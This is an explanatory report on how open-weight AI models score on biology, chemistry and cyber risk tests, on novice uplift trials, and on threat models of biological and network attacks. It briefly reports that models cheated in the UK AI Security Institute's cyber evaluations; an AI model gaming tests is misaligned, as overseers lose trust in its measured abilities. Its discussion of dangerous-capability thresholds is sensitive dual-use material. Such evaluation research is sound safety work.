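The fullest recent set of biology and chemistry scores comes from a developer, Reflection AI, which published it in the *Beam Model Technical Report* alongside its first open-weight model, Beam. The scores cover Beam and 12 other models: Kimi K3 and K2.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash, GLM-5.2 and 5.3, Qwen 3.8 Max, Inkling 1T, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Muse Glimmer and GPT-OSS-120B.

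Reflection ran each model with its recommended sampling settings and at its highest reasoning effort, allowing up to 65,536 tokens (word fragments) of output per call. It ran every biology test three times and combined the results. The models had tools for the two agentic tasks, both from ABC-Bench, but not for the four question-and-answer tests in biology: MBCT on molecular biology, WCB on rare expert knowledge, HPCT on dangerous pathogens and the text-only part of VCT.

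The table gives the scores in per cent, from highest to lowest.

| Test | Scores | Beam's place among 13 | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT, 200 questions | Kimi K3 59.3; Qwen 3.8 Max 59.0; Inkling 1T 51.8; Beam 48.5; DeepSeek V4 Flash 47.7; lowest model 43.2 | 8th | 33 |
| WCB, 96 questions | Kimi K3 47.9; Qwen 3.8 Max 43.4; DeepSeek V4 Pro 38.2; Beam 37.9; GLM-5.3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra 37.5 | 8th | 14 |
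| VCT, 107 text-only questions | GLM-5.2 56.4; Inkling 1T 55.5; Beam and DeepSeek V4 Pro 52.0; Kimi K3 and K2.6 50.5 | Joint 3rd | 21.1 |
| HPCT, 100 questions | Beam 61.0; GLM-5.2 60.7; Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max 60.0; lowest model 48.3 | 1st | 31 |
| Fragment Design, 10 DNA sequences | GLM-5.2, Inkling 1T and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 100; Beam 82.1 | 11th | None comparable |
| Screening Evasion, 10 DNA sequences | Kimi K3 46.2; Inkling 1T 31.2; Beam 27.9; Nemotron 3 Ultra 25.1 | 11th | None comparable |
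| WMDP chemistry, 408 questions | GLM-5.3 78.2; GLM-5.2 77.5; Kimi K3 77.0; Beam 62.4; lowest model 58.6 | Not ranked | 43.3 in the Shanghai report |

All 13 models exceeded the expert reference by at least 17 points on HPCT and at least 10 points on MBCT. These results are more impressive than they look because both tests use exact-match scoring.

Reflection acknowledges limits in these results. The VCT figures cover only the questions without images, so they miss part of what makes the test realistic. The expert figures for HPCT and MBCT come from questions matched to each specialist's field. This favours the experts, so if anything the figures understate the models' lead.

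An open-weight model can still be much weaker than these. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), from the model's developer, reports that Code World Model scored roughly level with the experts on text-only VCT and HPCT, and at or below other open models. So, unlike on WMDP, not every open model yet scores far above the specialists on these tests.

That developer's VCT run had 101 text-only questions. The later revision has 107, though the test got shorter overall, so SecureBio must have added text-only questions or rewritten some image-based ones as text, as well as removing other questions. This is another reason not to treat the gap between Code World Model's score and Beam's as a measure of progress.

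### Can a competitor's scores be trusted?

Reflection competes with the developers of the other 12 models. It also had an interest in those models scoring high, because it used the comparison to argue that Beam adds little to the risk from models already available.

Several features of the comparison limit how much this interest could have affected the numbers. SecureBio wrote the questions and answers for all the biology tests. Scoring MBCT, VCT and HPCT requires no judgement, because the model's selection either matches the answer or doesn't. Reflection also gave Beam and its rivals the same output limit, and it published a result unfavourable to Beam, which ranked first on HPCT, the question-and-answer test closest to developers' weapons thresholds.

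The WCB and Screening Evasion scores warrant more caution because three of the 13 models, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, also graded the answers. They could favour answers that resemble their own, but Reflection chose outside models as graders, so Beam did not grade itself.

Reflection's descriptions of the scores are not entirely neutral. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says Beam's 62.4% on WMDP chemistry shows limited capabilities. That score is low compared with GLM-5.3's 78.2%, but it is 19 points above the two specialists in the Shanghai report.

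Reflection also concluded that Beam's chemical knowledge stays at the level of general, publicly available science. WMDP cannot establish that on its own, because the test leaves out sensitive material, and a model that had learned that material would not score higher for it. The conclusion has to rest on the third-party assessment that Reflection also refers to, or on other evidence.

The chemistry scores are another reason not to join results from different testers into a trend. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.4% on the same 408 questions in the Shanghai report, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.9%. Both scores are higher than the best model's score in Reflection's much later comparison, even though open-weight models probably learned more chemistry in the meantime.

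The testing method is a likelier explanation. Reflection followed WMDP's procedure of taking the most probable letter as the answer, so no model could reason first. The Shanghai laboratory let reasoning models think for as long as they needed, which raised chemistry scores in all three of its paired comparisons. Faulty or ambiguous questions may also limit how high both sets of scores can go.

### Why the order of models changes

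Beam ranked first on HPCT, joint third on VCT, eighth on MBCT and WCB, and eleventh on both agentic tasks. Other models' ranks also varied by test. Kimi K3 led on MBCT, WCB and Screening Evasion but was behind four models on VCT. Inkling 1T had a perfect score on Fragment Design and ranked second on VCT, but scored more than seven points below Kimi K3 on MBCT.

In the Shanghai results, models' rankings also varied from test to test. DeepSeek-R1 came first on ProtocolQA but seventh of 21 on BioLP-bench, although both tests cover errors in laboratory procedures. Claude 4 Sonnet came second on BioLP-bench and thirteenth on WMDP chemistry.

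Some of this movement is noise. Three runs of HPCT produce 300 answers per model, and the published percentages correspond to 183 correct answers for Beam, which placed first by one answer over GLM-5.2. The three models tied for third had 180 each. On WCB, Beam had one fewer correct answer out of 288 than DeepSeek V4 Pro and one more than GLM-5.3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Running the same questions more often would not settle such close contests, because the choice of questions is itself a source of error. If a test has *n* questions and a model's true success rate on questions of that kind is *p*, the standard error from the choice of questions is at most about:

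√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error for a score of 60% on 100 questions is 4.9 percentage points. With a different 100 questions of the same kind, Beam could easily have scored 56% or 66%. Models tend to miss the same questions, so the gap between two models' scores usually varies less than either score. Even so, a gap of less than one point on HPCT doesn't show that one model has more knowledge of pathogens than another.

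Noise is a less convincing explanation for larger gaps. Kimi K3 beat Beam by nearly 11 points on MBCT's 200 questions and by 10 points on WCB, but their scores were within two points of each other on VCT and HPCT. This looks like a real difference in the models' knowledge. MBCT and WCB cover biology more generally, while VCT and HPCT concentrate on viruses and other pathogens, and a model's training data could easily cover one of these areas better than the other.

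Refusals may explain some of the rest. Beam refused 4.9% of the WCB questions, the second-highest rate in the group, and moves from eighth place to sixth if those questions are left out. MBCT, VCT and HPCT count refusals as wrong answers, so their scores could also understate the knowledge of a model that often refuses.

The two agentic tasks depend on skills that the questions do not test, such as writing code, checking results and keeping to a plan. They are also very small, with ten DNA sequences each. Beam placed eleventh on Fragment Design, where it passed 23 of 28 completed attempts and failed only five, one of them because it refused.

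Beam ranked eleventh on Screening Evasion with an average score of 27.9%, but it ranked fifth with 51.6% when Reflection counted only the best of three attempts at each sequence. Reflection attributes the difference to Beam's inconsistent choice of approach, which was sometimes sound and sometimes earned little or no credit from the graders.

### What this does to a single ranking of biological risk

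A single ranking of models by biological risk can depend on how much each test counts. On the two pathogen tests, VCT and HPCT, Beam averages 56.5%, slightly ahead of Kimi K3 at 55.3%. If the average also includes MBCT, WCB, Screening Evasion and WMDP chemistry, Kimi K3 leads with 56.8% to Beam's 48.3%. Both averages use published scores, and neither weighting is obviously wrong.

A threat model can help to choose between them. Someone worried about a trained scientist who needs help with an unfamiliar pathogen would give most weight to HPCT and VCT. WCB might be more relevant for a scientist trying to design something new, and the agentic tasks would matter more for a group that wants to automate steps on a computer. Readers cannot tell whether a model's place in a ranking matters unless they know which kind of attacker the ranking covers.

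Averaging also assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, which is doubtful for a process in which every step has to work. A model with excellent scores on three steps and a very poor one on a fourth might be less useful to an attacker than a model that is mediocre at all four. But open weights allow a person to use different models for different steps. If GLM-5.2 is better at virology and Kimi K3 at general biology, a person can use both. The best available score on each test may then be more informative about the danger from open-weight models as a group than any single model's average.

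Combining knowledge and refusals in one score can also make a more knowledgeable model look safer. Shanghai AI Lab calculated a "safety score" for hazardous biology by averaging four numbers: the error rate on WMDP biology, the error rate on a test of predicting whether proteins are toxic, and the refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests. A higher score is meant to indicate a safer model. Llama 3.1 405B gets 0.48 and Qwen 2.5 7B gets 0.35. The larger model did better on both knowledge tests but gets the higher safety score because it refused more often.

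That might be a fair result for a model that people can use only through its developer's website. But both of these models are open-weight, and someone with the weights can train away the refusals and keep the knowledge. For such models it makes more sense to report knowledge and refusals separately, as Reflection did by using BioTIER, SecureBio's test of refusals. Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the high-risk requests, Beam 64.6% and GPT-OSS-120B 61.3%, and none of the other ten refused more than 35.9%. Beam had the second-highest refusal rate in the group and the highest HPCT score, which a single combined number would not show.

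SecureBio's *2025 in Review* calls the link between benchmark performance and real-world risk an open question. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) worry that inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security. A low place in a ranking could do the same, because even the lowest of Reflection's 13 models scored 48.3% on HPCT, far above the expert reference. Coming last in this group therefore does not show that a model knows little about dangerous pathogens.

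## Does a high biology score mean a model would help someone cause harm?

All 13 open-weight models in Reflection's comparison outscored the experts on practical questions about dangerous pathogens, but an attacker has to do much more than answer questions. When researchers gave models to beginners, the results varied widely by task. In a large laboratory trial, beginners with some of the best models of mid-2025 completed a core set of virology tasks no more often than beginners with only the internet. In a computer-based study, beginners with many of the same models were about four times as accurate as those without them. A high score is therefore better evidence about some parts of an attack than about others.

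### Which stages of an attack the tests cover

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes biological harm as the result of a series of steps. Someone has to want to cause harm, form a plan, make a dangerous biological agent and release it, and the attack fails if any step fails.

The table divides a similar chain into six stages and shows which public tests are relevant to each. It includes the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), a set of open-ended prompts that Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*.

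| Stage | What it requires | Tests that bear on it | What those tests leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | A decision to cause harm | None | The person's motives |
| Planning | Choosing a method and understanding the science | WMDP, WCB, B3 | Whether a person could turn the answers into a workable plan |
| Acquisition | Materials, equipment and somewhere to work | Parts of ABC-Bench, B3 | Money, premises and the risk of attracting notice |
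| Laboratory work | Carrying out procedures and fixing the ones that fail | ProtocolQA, BioLP-bench, MBCT, VCT, HPCT, parts of ABC-Bench | Hands-on skill and persistence |
| Production | Making enough material of good enough quality | B3 | Practical experience |
| Delivery | Exposing people to the material | B3 | Practical experience |

Most of the public questions are about planning and laboratory work, and they test only the knowledge of each that a person could write down.

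Some tests resemble the work an attacker would do more closely than others. Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative about real risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench, because it targets practical know-how relevant to making animal pathogens. They also doubt that an attacker would face the problem ProtocolQA poses, since the attacker could look up the correct version of the procedure.

Liu and colleagues argue that question-and-answer tests have shown that models have expert knowledge, but not that they can use it in work with many steps and tools. Their ABC-Bench results are good evidence that models can do so on a computer, but weaker evidence about laboratory work, because the authors checked only the robot task in a laboratory.

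### How one difficult step limits the gain

Suppose the museum from the earlier example asks an untrained volunteer to repair its grandfather clock. The volunteer has a 20% chance of working out a correct plan and a 5% chance of then doing the delicate work by hand without breaking anything. If the two are independent, the chance of a working clock is:

0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%

A chatbot now raises the volunteer's chance of a correct plan to 60% but does nothing for the hands-on work:

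0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03, or 3%

The chatbot has tripled the chance of success, yet 97 volunteers in 100 would still fail.

A volunteer who builds model ships might manage the delicate work half the time. The same chatbot would raise that person's chance of building a working clock from 10% to 30%, which is 20 more working clocks per 100 attempts instead of two. A professional clockmaker who already plans correctly 95% of the time would gain almost nothing, because even perfect planning would multiply the overall chance of success by only 1.05.

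How much these gains matter depends on how many people try and how bad a success would be. Two extra successes per 100 attempts would make little difference to the museum's repairs, but they would matter a great deal if each one could start a pandemic, even if few people tried.

The calculation also assumes that the volunteer gets one attempt at the hands-on work. With ten attempts, each with the same 5% chance, the volunteer would succeed at least once about 40% of the time. The chatbot would then raise the overall chance from 8% to 24%. The same help with planning can therefore be much more valuable to someone who has the time and spare parts to try again.

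The chatbot might also help with the hands-on step. If it can explain why the pendulum keeps stopping, it might raise the chance of success at that step from 5% to 10%, and the overall chance from 3% to 6%. This is the main reason to pay more attention to a troubleshooting test such as VCT than to a quiz on facts, although advice helps only if the volunteer can act on it.

A test score does not measure any of these probabilities. A 40-point gain on a planning test does not mean that people using the model will succeed at planning 40 points more often, and it does not show how hard the other steps are. The same gain can therefore add a lot of risk or very little.

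### What different people lack

Beginners lack most of what a biological attack would require, including the knowledge to recognise a model's wrong answers. A trained biologist has laboratory skills and might lack only experience with a particular organism. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to bridge such gaps. A well-funded group can hire people with the skills it needs, so ordinary laboratory advice might add little. It might gain more from very rare expertise, or from needing fewer people who could reveal its plans.

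A model with a high VCT score may therefore help people with some training but no experience of the particular problem more than it helps virologists or the beginners whom developers' lower thresholds describe. Experts wrote the test's questions in technical language. A trained person can ask a model a similarly precise question and discard a bad answer, but a beginner may not know what to ask.

Zhang proposes that evaluators specify the attacker in advance. Otherwise, they could test a model with beginners, find little uplift and wrongly conclude that the model would not help a trained biologist.

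### A trial in a working laboratory

The best public evidence on beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

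Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions or teaching beyond safety training and an introduction to using AI. They had to choose their materials from an inventory that included items they didn't need.

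The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models achieved this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

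The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and a separate panel of specialists and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. The tasks proved much harder than either group expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to AI made a participant about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. These results are reasonable evidence against a very large effect on beginners, but weak evidence for any particular smaller effect.

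The same statistical model estimated that AI made people only 1.32 times as likely to complete all three core tasks. Applying the 1.4 to each task would overstate that ratio as 2.7. One likely reason for the difference is that assembling DNA was the one task on which the group with AI did slightly worse.

The clearest benefit was in growing cells. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models finished about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants, but it was significant among those who attended nearly every session. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn that progress into success, but the trial was too short to test this.

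### Why strong models did not help more

The participants could use very capable models: OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, all without the filters that normally block hazardous answers. GPT-5 became available partway through and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week.

Hong and colleagues chose these developers' models partly for their strong results on VCT and ProtocolQA. According to AI Frontiers, o3 scored at the 95th percentile of expert virologists on VCT. Participants switched freely between models, so no single VCT score describes the help they received.

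The researchers offer two explanations for the gap between the test scores and the laboratory results. Beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. They may also fail to use a model well, even after four hours of training. For example, 40% never uploaded an image, although judging the health of cells is partly a visual skill. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and over the eight weeks, people with models became less confident that the models were helping.

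However, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have changed the result much. The models also often suggested the wrong sequences or materials when participants were assembling DNA.

Those mistakes are a reason not to assume the trial's result holds for current models. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, three open-weight models passed every completed attempt at Fragment Design, ABC-Bench's DNA design task. Models that no longer make such mistakes might help beginners more, but only a new trial could show how much.

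### What the same generation of models did on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, studied beginners doing biology tasks on computers, with many of the same models. Scale AI and SecureBio recruited 57 people for eight sets of tasks, including VCT, HPCT, MBCT, WCB and ABC-Bench. Ten people without a scientific background worked on the written questions over two months, alternating between having access to models and having only the internet. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task, with or without models.

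With models, the beginners were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also outscored the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the information they needed, despite the models' safeguards.

The table sets the scores beside the results with people.

| What researchers measured | Result |
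|---|---|
| o3 alone on VCT | 95th percentile of expert virologists |
| Beginners' accuracy on eight sets of computer-based tasks | 4.16 times as high with models |
| Beginners' success at a typical laboratory task | About 1.4 times as high with models (interval includes no effect) |
| Beginners' success at all three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without |

The researchers measured success on the computer tasks with test questions that the models could already answer well. A beginner could improve simply by passing on a model's answer, which helps explain the large gain. The models alone often scored higher than the beginners who used them, which suggests that people sometimes ignored good answers or asked poor questions.

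The study still answers one objection to tests such as VCT, that only an expert could get expert answers out of a model, because people with no scientific background got many of them. But they had precise questions written by specialists, whereas the laboratory participants had to work out for themselves what had gone wrong. The study therefore shows that beginners can obtain expert knowledge when they have a good question, but not that they would think of the question or be able to use the answer.

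The 4.16 figure also warrants caution because only ten people did the written tests, everyone knew whether they had a model, and a few found some of the public questions online. The lower end of the interval is still well above one, so these problems seem unlikely to explain the whole effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* similarly suggests, based on the two studies, that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work.

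### Earlier trials and Reflection's comparison of two models

Earlier studies mostly tested planning. Peppin and colleagues review a 2023 exercise in which small groups of students used chatbots to plan an attack. Its organisers concluded that such models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible, but they had no comparison group that used only the internet. Later studies added one. RAND tested 45 people and OpenAI tested 100, half of them biologists with doctorates, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from using a model. The models in those studies are now several generations old.

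Results from planning studies then began to change. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a controlled trial in which people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without a model, and people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. It also lists two laboratory studies from 2025. One, with eight participants, found no evidence of uplift, and the other, with ten, found a trend in favour of AI. Both were too small to support firm conclusions.

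Before releasing Beam, Reflection ran a planning trial with 20 people who had no scientific background and at most an undergraduate education. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. They spent five hours writing a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and did no laboratory work. Specialists had drawn up a weighted list of 14 things a workable plan should contain, and an expert graded each plan against it.

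Users averaged 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam. Reflection presents this as evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam, but the difference comes from very few people. Eight of the ten Kimi K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, so both medians were zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the group's average would have been about 1.1.

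Only three people in the trial scored above zero. Two had used Kimi K3 and one had used Beam, which is the most even split possible. The trial therefore gives almost no reason to think that one model is more likely than the other to help a beginner produce a partly workable plan.

Refusals also complicate the comparison, because Beam refuses far more high-risk requests than Kimi K3, though the two models score nearly the same on VCT and HPCT. If refusals lowered the Beam group's scores, the advantage could disappear once someone trained Beam to stop refusing.

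Reflection also concludes that neither model gives beginners material uplift, but the trial could not show that because no group worked without a model. Averages and medians may also be the wrong figures to use. If one beginner in ten can get much further than the rest in five hours, that person matters more in a threat model about rare, catastrophic attacks than the nine who scored nothing. Still, a single high score on a written plan doesn't show that the plan would work, or that the model was responsible for it.

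### Does a lack of skill or equipment keep the risk low?

Peppin and colleagues argue that tests of biological knowledge lack theoretical validity, meaning that nobody has soundly explained how what they measure leads to harm. An attacker usually needs information early on, and must still obtain materials, do the laboratory work and release the result. In December 2024 they knew of no experiment linking access to information through a model to success at those later stages, and they concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Their paper has authors from the AI developers Cohere and Mistral as well as from universities and research institutes.

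Their criticism of the tests is more convincing than their conclusion about risk. Without evidence linking knowledge to harm, a high score is hard to interpret, but the lack of evidence doesn't show that the link is weak. The planning studies they reviewed were small and used older models. Hong and colleagues have since run part of the missing experiment, and their interval includes both no effect and a doubling of success at a typical task.

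Sceptics often stress manual tacit knowledge, such as how to keep cells free of contamination, which even practical written questions cannot test. Ho and Berg accept this limit but think sceptics may overstate its importance. In their reading, expert virologists do not treat manual skill as clearly more important than other obstacles. Some tacit knowledge is also mental, such as knowing which of several likely causes to check first. A model that does well on VCT has probably acquired some of this mental knowledge.

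In the laboratory trial, more than half of the beginners managed to grow cells with only the internet to help them. Many specialists had expected this to be hard without a teacher, because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye. Assembling DNA, which depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials, proved much harder. Manual skill may therefore be less of a barrier for some tasks than sceptics assume, but the models of 2025 still made too many mistakes to remove some of the intellectual barriers.

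Equipment may be a harder obstacle to overcome. Ho and Berg report that virologists consider a well-equipped laboratory expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. The usual reply is that many people already have access to one, and that some attacks might not need one. The laboratory trial cannot settle this because it provided the building, equipment and materials. Its success rates probably overstate the chances of an attacker starting with nothing, and may understate those of an attacker with more time, motivation or money than a paid volunteer.

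When SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety released VCT, a guest commentary in AI Frontiers argued that a model with expert-level skill at troubleshooting virology lab work would help anyone working with viruses, including someone with bad intentions. The commentary also argued that the scarcity of virologists had kept the risk low. Since only a few hundred people come from the top virology programmes and hundreds of millions can use a chatbot, it claimed that public models had increased biological risk by orders of magnitude.

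That estimate treats everyone who can use a chatbot as if they had gained a virologist's skill. The laboratory trial is strong evidence against this for beginners, and most chatbot users have no laboratory. The argument is more convincing when limited to people who already have relevant skills. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials for such work. If someone in or near that group is stuck on one unfamiliar problem, good advice could remove the last obstacle, and a trial with beginners provides little evidence about them.

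Ho and Berg conclude that the tests make a serious biological risk plausible but don't show that it exists. They therefore think Anthropic was largely justified in switching on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Plausibility is a reasonable standard for taking precautions, because an attack could happen before there is proof, but it is a weaker basis for claiming that a particular model has crossed a threshold.

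### A test that starts from the threat model

The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark tries to tie its questions more closely to harm by starting with the attack. Ackerman and colleagues say most existing tests consist of separate questions that miss the connections between stages of an attack. They also say these tests leave out differences between attackers and concentrate on biology, even though important parts of an attack are not biological. Most check whether an answer is correct, not whether it improves on what a person could find with a search engine.

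Finally, they criticize the choice of organisms in the tests. Test writers often avoid pathogens with a history as weapons, for good reason. But the public record on those pathogens differs from the record on ordinary laboratory organisms, so a model's knowledge of laboratory organisms may be a poor guide to its knowledge of those pathogens.

The researchers built B3 by dividing a bacterial attack into categories, then tasks, then the questions an attacker would need to answer. From these they derived 1,010 prompts, aiming for prompts a person could not answer with ordinary search tools. The benchmark comes without model answers, which the researchers say reduces the danger of including real pathogens.

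In a pilot, 15 specialists assessed 942 answers from an open-weight model whose name the researchers withheld. The group included microbiologists and people who study biodefence or covert operations. They rated each answer for accuracy, completeness, novelty and danger to the public, and estimated how likely an ordinary user would be to accept it rather than look elsewhere.

This design fits the clock example better than a single percentage does. If a model answers planning questions very well but laboratory questions poorly, B3 can show the difference, and an evaluator can consider which stage would stop a given attacker. Ackerman and colleagues conclude from the pilot that B3 is a workable way to identify the main sources of a model's risk.

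But no users took part, so the specialists were predicting what a user would do with an answer. Such predictions may be unreliable, since far fewer beginners succeeded in the laboratory trial than experts had expected. Human grading also makes B3 slow to repeat. Each specialist rated roughly 200 to 400 answers for a single model, while software can mark all of VCT as soon as a model finishes answering. Nemesys Insights, which developed B3 with Frontier Design Group, also wrote the grading scheme for Reflection's planning trial, so B3 and that trial are not independent attempts to measure the same risk.

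## Do public cyber tests show what a model can do in an attack?

Public cyber tests come closer to a real attack than biology tests do, because a model can break into a copy of real software without harming anyone. They still leave out much of what makes an attack difficult, such as getting into a network and avoiding its defenders. In 2026 they showed leading open-weight models some months behind the best American ones, though the size of the gap varied by test. None of them could have established on its own that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the top level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework.

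### How close a test can come to the act

A biology test has to stop before the dangerous part, which is why the beginners in the laboratory trial made a harmless virus. In a cyber test, evaluators can put the target software in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and let the model attack it from start to finish. The model also does the hacking itself, so it matters much less whether a beginner could follow its advice.

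A public cyber test can use a target that is as well protected as software in real use. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley) tests whether models can attack Chrome's V8 engine with its normal protections switched on. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working attack based on one of the V8 flaws used in the test. Full success on ExploitBench is therefore close to work that specialists do for money.

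The automatic checks can be strict too. For several milestones, ExploitBench hides a random value that a model can read only if it has the access it claims. Such checks are useful because models take shortcuts. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The table shows how the main types of test differ.

| Test | What the model starts with | What it must do | What it would also face in a real attack |
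|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cyber | A multiple-choice question | Recall or work out a fact | All the practical work |
| Cybench | A small, deliberately weak system | Retrieve a hidden piece of text | Larger and better-protected software |
| CVE-Bench | A web application with a severe known flaw | Attack the application | Targets without such a flaw |
| ExploitBench | A known flaw in well-protected software, with the code that fixed it | Turn the flaw into control of the program | Finding the flaw, and further layers of protection |
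| The Last Ones | Access to a simulated company network | Carry out a chain of 32 steps | Getting in, and defenders who respond |

These tests measure different abilities, so they cannot be ranked on a single scale of difficulty. ExploitBench requires great skill against one strong target, while The Last Ones requires a model to keep to a plan through many weaker targets. A criminal group might need only the second ability if its victims have poor security.

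### Two public tests can rank the same models differently

CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and published its scores beside those of six other models. All seven models are now old, but the results show how much the choice of test can matter. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 66.7 | 46.9 |
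| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat gpt-oss by 8.3 points on CVE-Bench and trailed it by 9.5 points on Cybench. Judged only by CVE-Bench, Kimi would look like the most dangerous open-weight model in the table, but judged only by Cybench, it would look no better than DeepSeek V3.1. Averaged across the two tests, the models score almost the same, about 45% for Kimi and 46% for gpt-oss.

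Chance could account for this reversal. Each test has 40 tasks, so if CAISI used all of them, each gap is three or four tasks. A score near 45% has a standard error of about eight points from the choice of tasks.

Chance is much less likely to explain why GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 scored one point apart on CVE-Bench but 27 points apart on Cybench. The two tests probably measure partly different skills, so a model that is good at attacking websites may not be equally good at puzzles. CVE-Bench uses real web applications because its developers considered capture-the-flag puzzles, the kind of task used in Cybench, too abstract.

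Newer models show the same pattern. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks and Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. On ExploitBench, however, Mythos Preview took full control of the program for 18 of the 41 flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so for at most one.

### What separates a crash from control

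ExploitBench has 16 milestones in five groups. Two are for reaching the faulty code, three for triggering the flaw, four for gaining limited control inside the engine's own protective barrier, and five for extending access beyond that barrier. The last two are for controlling what the program does next and for running any code on the target, known as arbitrary code execution.

Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models in spring 2026, allowing up to 300 turns per attempt. The models usually reached the faulty code and often caused a crash, but they rarely got past the barrier. Only GPT-5.5 achieved arbitrary code execution, on one flaw, and only when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool.

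These models might have looked close to Mythos Preview on a test that counted crashes as successes. The results also suggest that the public models lacked ability rather than encouragement. Feedback during an attempt sometimes saved time and sometimes made the result worse, but none of them reached full control with it.

Failure on ExploitBench doesn't show that a model is harmless. Bugcrowd, a security company where Brumley also works, points out that the test doesn't include easier targets, and argues that public models can probably already take control of less protected software. The company sells security services, so it benefits from concern about such attacks, but the inference is reasonable because many organisations run software much easier to attack than Chrome.

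### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

CAISI and AISI used ExploitBench and a simulated network to assess Kimi K3 in July 2026. The table gives the results from UK AISI / CAISI, except for the American average on ExploitBench, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* took from the institutes' chart.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
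| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Flaws with arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress on The Last Ones | Step 17 of 32 | Step 11 | 28.5 steps |
| Full completions of The Last Ones | 1 in 10 attempts | – | Up to 7 in 10 |

Kimi K3's 32% does not mean that it successfully attacked a third of the targets. As Epoch AI explains, the usual ExploitBench score is the average share of the 16 milestones that a model reaches. On that scoring, a model that triggered every flaw and never got any further would reach five milestones each time:

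5/16 = 31%

Kimi K3 scored almost the same, although it may have got further on some flaws and less far on others. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, which is clearer evidence of a gap between it and the American models. Even so, after 41 failures in a row, its success rate on similar flaws could still be as high as about 7%.

The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Kimi K3 finished one of its ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, so the other nine must have averaged about step 15.

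A model that succeeds in only one in ten attempts might still be good enough for an attacker. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. The main obstacle would be that failed attempts against a real company could alert it.

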